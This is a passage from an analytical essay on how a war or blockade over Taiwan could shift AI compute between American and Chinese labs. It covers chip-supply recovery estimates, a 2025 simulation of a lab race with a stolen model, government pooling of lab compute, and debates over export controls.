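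A negotiated settlement could be worse for American labs than a long war. China might use a blockade to demand looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC and ASML. A government that didn't consider AI important might accept. Chinese labs would then gain compute quickly, without waiting for SMIC to catch up.

### Twenty months or fifteen years

Published estimates of the recovery time differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a 2022 essay's prediction that a war over Taiwan would reduce world chip production to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

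The 2022 essay assumes that the world would lose materials and expertise as well as factories. Samsung's and Intel's factories need materials from Taiwan that other countries would take years to replace. New factories might open after about three years but produce few working chips, because TSMC's engineers hold much of the knowledge needed to run them well. One expert quoted in the essay therefore expected the industry to be at least a decade behind.

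A 20-month recovery looks too optimistic if it means replacing TSMC's volume. TSMC's chief executive says even TSMC needs two to three years to build a new factory. Another company might match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still make only a small fraction as many chips.

But the 15-year estimate covers all chips, and AI companies could recover sooner than everyone else. Many of the world's advanced processors go into phones and PCs, and AI companies could outbid the makers of those devices for whatever Samsung, Intel and TSMC's American factories produced. The essay also predates the AI boom, which has given American companies far more money to spend on factories.

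Who would lead in compute when normal supply returned depends on which of these estimates is right. In 20 months, China could add only about 3 million H100-equivalents even if its output tripled in the second year, so the United States would keep almost all of its advantage. In 15 years, growth of 25% a year would be enough for China to overtake the United States. That assumes Chinese factories could keep growing without Taiwanese materials or foreign help with their machines, which is doubtful given the essay's own account of the supply chain.

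### A simulated war and a stolen model

A small simulation from 2025 combined a war over Taiwan with AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which an American and a Chinese lab race to build superhuman AI. The American lab starts with nine times as much compute as the Chinese one. Before the war, the American lab's compute grows 3.4-fold each year and the Chinese lab's grows fivefold.

When the war begins, the simulation cuts America's supply of new chips to between a twelfth and an eighteenth of its former level. The US government merges the country's labs, which gives the leader 2.5 times as much compute, and China does the same. In some versions, China also steals the best American model in January 2027 and immediately gains all the progress the Americans have made.

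| How progress depends on compute | Start of war | Stolen model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of compute | March or November 2026 | No | The American lab keeps its lead |
| Square root of compute | March 2026 | Yes | American lead of 3 months |
| Square root of compute | November 2026 | Yes | American lead of 8 months |
| In proportion to compute | March 2026 | No | Level after 37 months |
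| In proportion to compute | November 2026 | No | Level after 41 months |

The counts of 37 and 41 months begin in May 2025. Both dates for the war have now passed, but the comparison still shows that a later war leaves the American lab with a longer lead, because the lab receives eight more months of normal deliveries.

The theft matters so much because it removes the lead the American lab built up before the war. Afterwards, the lab can rebuild that lead only by having more compute than its rival. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, a lab with five times as much compute advances only about 2.2 times as fast.

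The simulation's most important assumption is that American compute grows more slowly once the war begins, while Chinese compute keeps growing fivefold every year. As a result, the merged Chinese lab overtakes the merged American one in compute about 15 months after a war that begins in March 2026. This is why the two labs draw level when progress is proportional to compute.

Fivefold growth is very hard to reconcile with the evidence on Chinese production. If Chinese compute only doubled every year in the same simulation, the Chinese lab would never overtake, because even the reduced American deliveries grow faster. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how much a stolen model could matter than of how quickly China could overtake the US in chips.

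### What government pooling would do to the gap

In a long cut-off, the US government might combine the labs' compute for defense or to stay ahead of China. Together, the five leading labs used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. That is more than the 2.5-fold gain in the simulation. At its pre-war pace, OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to grow that much.

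A full merger would end the gap between the companies while it lasted, because researchers from every lab could use the best methods and models that any of them had developed. When the merger ended, the gap in compute might return as the companies took back their own chips, but the gap in software could stay small because their staff would remember what they had learned.

The government could instead choose one lab and order cloud companies to serve it first. If OpenAI received half of the compute that the other four labs used, it would have about 3.9 million H100-equivalents and DeepMind would have 0.8 million. OpenAI would go from having 1.1 times as much compute as its nearest rival to having about 5 times as much. With no new chips for sale, the other labs could not recover without the government's help.

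A tax on compute would have neither effect. If every lab had to give a quarter of its chips to a public project, all of them would slow down, but the ratios between their amounts of compute would stay the same. The labs that worked most closely with the project could still learn things the others didn't.

Pooled chips would also be less useful than their total suggests. They are in different places, and software for Nvidia's chips doesn't run unchanged on TPUs or Trainium. SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers. A merged lab could run many more experiments and serve more users, but it couldn't immediately use all 6.1 million H100-equivalents to train one model.

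It is hard to predict which approach Washington would take. According to Domino Theory, the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each in mid-2025, so it has preferred to work with several labs in peacetime. But the government has also intervened against a single lab. Zhou notes that when the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

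China might find pooling easier, since the Communist Party has more power over Chinese companies. China would also have more to gain, because it has few chips and they are split among many developers. But pooling would reduce the competition among Chinese labs, which has produced a new leading model every few months.

### Whether China's dependence on TSMC makes a cut-off less likely

Thompson argues that the United States should want China to depend on TSMC. If America alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC's factories, which it could do with missiles, without an invasion. Thompson would therefore let Nvidia sell chips to China and let Huawei buy from TSMC again, but would ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories.

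This policy would narrow the gap between American and Chinese labs in peacetime in return for a lower risk of war. China would also have more to lose in a cut-off, because its labs would rely on the same factories as American ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes such sales and has compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree with Thompson that export controls have made Taiwan's factories a more tempting target. They add that China's incentive is strongest now, because an attack would do less damage to American AI once TSMC's factories in the United States can work independently. But they think political goals will matter most in any decision to attack. In August 2022, two months before the main controls on AI chips began, China held exercises that simulated a blockade, so selling it more chips may not change its plans much.

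Thompson also doubts that companies will pay to protect themselves against a war that may never happen. He thinks they are more likely to support Samsung or Intel because TSMC can't meet ordinary demand. Competition would push TSMC to expand faster, and some of the new factories would be outside Taiwan. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, but its chief executive expects this to add almost nothing to that year's supply and only a little in 2027.
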